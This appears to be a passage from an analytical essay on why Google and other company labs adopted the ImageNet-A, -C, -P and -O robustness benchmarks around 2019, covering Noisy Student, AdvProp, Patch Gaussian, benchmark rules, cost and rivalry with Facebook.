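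These contacts make the quick adoption easier to understand, but it might have been just as quick without them. The Noisy Student team thanks Hendrycks and Orhan in the published paper, but the two may have helped only after the team had picked the tests. Orhan tested Facebook's networks on all three sets within months of ImageNet-A's release, and his paper mentions no help from the test makers or Facebook beyond what they had made public.

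Good practice did not spread from one Google group to another, even though Cubuk had co-written the Patch Gaussian paper and helped with RandAugment for Noisy Student. When Lopes and colleagues combined Patch Gaussian with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image distortions, they removed the contrast and colour changes because ImageNet-C has similar ones. They acknowledged that some of the remaining operations could still overlap with the test. Five months later the Noisy Student team used RandAugment, which includes brightness and contrast operations, and did not mention the overlap until a later version of their paper.

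### Low cost and permissive rules

A lab could run these tests on a network it already had, without retraining it. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for scoring existing networks, and all three tests use ImageNet's own classes. The makers put the files and code online, including a version of ImageNet-C sized for Google's Inception networks, which take larger images than most.

Running the tests takes a negligible amount of computing for a company lab. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P together hold about 19 million images, over 15 million of them frames from ImageNet-P. The final Noisy Student network processed about 13 billion images in its last round of training, so running it on all three tests would add roughly 0.15% to that number. The added share of computation is even smaller, because scoring an image takes less computation than training on it.

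By June 2019 Google's researchers had a version of ImageNet-C in their own toolkit. The benchmark's makers had saved its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also had slight JPEG damage. Lopes and colleagues therefore also scored their networks on 12 corruptions without the extra compression, using files from TensorFlow Datasets, Google's public library of ready-to-load data. This shows that Google was maintaining the test as well as using it, although it also created a second score under the same name. The team's ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 71.4 on the released files and 87.2 on the uncompressed version. The second figure was higher because they divided by the errors of their own ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet's.

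Tests that take little work to run also suit researchers on short appointments, who can't easily spend several months collecting photos, as the makers of ImageNet-A did. Nicolas Ford and Raphael Gontijo Lopes were in Google's AI Residency, a research training programme, when they wrote their papers, and Cihang Xie was an intern. This explanation is an inference from the footnotes, and nobody involved gave it as a reason.

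The rules for ImageNet-C probably mattered as much as its price. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to train on ImageNet "and on whatever other training sets the investigator wishes to include". This let Google use JFT and let Orhan test networks that Facebook had trained on Instagram photos. A rule limiting training to ImageNet's 1.3 million images would have excluded both record claims that followed.

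Unlike ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O comes with an inconvenient restriction on training data. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ImageNet-O in a later revision of the ImageNet-A paper. It consists of 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a good classifier should have low confidence in its answers on them. The pictures come from the full ImageNet collection, so the test becomes trivial for a network that has trained on that collection. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend testing only networks that have trained on nothing beyond the 1,000 classes. That excludes BiT-M and makes scores for networks pre-trained on huge web collections hard to interpret.

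Lopes and colleagues also did not strictly follow the rule against training on the test corruptions. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise, one of the 15 corruptions, to a patch of each training image. In the ImageNet experiments the patches could be up to 350 pixels wide on images 224 pixels across, so the noise could cover the whole image. The group acknowledged the problem and also reported an average without the three noise corruptions. For their best network, a ResNet-200, the mCE fell from 67.5 to 60.4 overall and from 68.6 to 63.4 without the noise corruptions. Since all 15 corruptions count equally, the 12 others account for $\left(12 \times 5.2\right)/15 \approx 4.2$ of the 7.1-point drop, and the three noise corruptions account for the remaining 2.9.

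### Room for improvement

By 2019 the gains on ordinary ImageNet had become small. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that clean accuracy was nearing its ceiling, and that corruption robustness might be a better measure of future progress than top-1 error. Orhan reached a similar view after finding that the Facebook networks' scores on the newer tests had risen much faster than their ImageNet accuracy. The Big Transfer team wrote that standard benchmarks seemed close to saturation. Two of these three opinions came from people outside the companies.

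AdvProp is a good example of what a harder test can add. During training, an attack algorithm slightly alters a copy of each batch of photos to raise the network's error, and the network trains on both the originals and the copies. Earlier researchers had also trained on such mixtures, but this usually lowered accuracy on ordinary photos. Cihang Xie and colleagues suspected that mixing the two kinds of image disrupted batch normalization, which assumes that the images in a batch are alike. They gave the altered images their own normalization layers and dropped those layers at test time. The table compares three ways of training an EfficientNet-B7.

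| Training | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-A top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 59.4 | 37.7% |
| Altered copies, shared normalization | 85.1% | 56.0 | 40.4% |
| AdvProp | 85.2% | 52.9 | 44.7% |

On ImageNet, AdvProp beat the older way of using altered images by 0.1 points, or about 50 of the 50,000 validation photos. That difference is too small to show that the separate layers help a network of this size. On ImageNet-A it led by 4.3 points, or about 320 of 7,500 photos, and its mCE on ImageNet-C was 3.1 lower. A lab comparing methods on its largest networks had a practical reason to want tests like these, because the differences between methods were larger on them.

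Google may also have chosen the tests because its gains looked larger on them. AdvProp improved on ordinary training by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 7.0 on ImageNet-A, and Cihang Xie's team gave both figures in their abstract. The difference is partly an effect of counting in points, since the network had far more errors left to correct on ImageNet-A. But AdvProp also removed a larger share of the errors there, about 11% compared with about 4.5% on ImageNet. Qizhe Xie and colleagues likewise presented the "outsized impact on robustness" as a main result. It is plausible that the larger gains influenced the choice of tests, but no one at Google wrote that they did.

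Private data may have made the tests even more attractive to company labs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on ten times as much public data added less than 10 points of accuracy on ImageNet-A. Google and Facebook had hundreds of millions of photos that the test makers could not use, and a test on which public data barely helped gave them a good way to show what those collections could do.

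### Facebook's score as a target

Orhan's study gave Google a published score to beat, and the competitor in the November papers was clearly Facebook. The Noisy Student team's abstract compares their network with the Facebook network that needed 3.5 billion Instagram images. Cihang Xie's team compared their best ImageNet accuracy, 85.5%, with that network's and pointed out that Facebook had used about 3,000 times as many training images and 9.4 times as many weights.

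Qizhe Xie and colleagues at Google also contrasted their method with an earlier Facebook method, which had used self-training to raise a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 81.2%. They wrote that the Facebook researchers "did not show significant improvements" on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, which could mean that the researchers had found no improvement or had never run the tests. Either way, it is the clearest written sign that the Google team saw these scores as a way to distinguish its work from Facebook's.

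The AdvProp team made a narrower claim, that their ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A scores were the best so far for networks that use no extra data and do not train on the test's distortions. The claim had to exclude Facebook's network, for which Orhan eventually reported 61.0% on ImageNet-A, well above AdvProp's 44.7%. Even the narrower claim is hard to reconcile with the Noisy Student paper. The supervised L2 in that paper also used no extra photos, and it beat AdvProp on both tests, with 49.6% on ImageNet-A and an mCE of 47.5 on the 224-pixel ImageNet-C files.

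There is good evidence that rivalry shaped how Google presented its scores. It is a weaker explanation for why company labs adopted the tests, because Ford's and Lopes's groups were already working with ImageNet-C before Orhan published anything about Facebook.

### What outside readers heard

Google's research site repeats the abstract by Xie and colleagues, including all three robustness gains. Coverage for a wider audience was sometimes much vaguer. *Self-Training for Sharper Vision*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an ImageNet accuracy of 87.4%, the figure from the paper's first version. It gives no robustness scores and says only that Noisy Student matched or exceeded earlier records on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. It therefore omits the 16.6% baseline that Google soon had to replace. The article also describes the three tests as subsets of ImageNet,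 which is wrong for ImageNet-A.

### Later use

Company researchers kept reporting results on the tests after 2019. Google's study of dataset and network size in July 2020 used both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. OpenAI reported ImageNet-A results for CLIP in 2021, and Meta did the same in 2025 for two image networks, DINOv3 and Perception Encoder.

Networks soon had little room left to improve on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues, who made the test, found that a DenseNet-121 got about 2% of the photos right, and they put their graduate students' accuracy at about 90%. By January 2020, within half a year of the test's release, Noisy Student got 83.7%, which left the best network about 6 points, or some 470 photos, behind the students. Networks may still be able to pass human accuracy, since an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues suggests that a network can recognise nearly all the photos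 if something else chooses the framing.

As the best scores approach that level, ImageNet-A becomes less useful for ranking leading models. One point is 75 photos, and the choice of framing can change a score by far more than that. ImageNet-C left more room for improvement in 2020, when Noisy Student still got about 22% of the corrupted images wrong. It is unclear how many of those a better network could get right, because the harshest corruptions destroy most of the picture and the makers published no human score for comparison.
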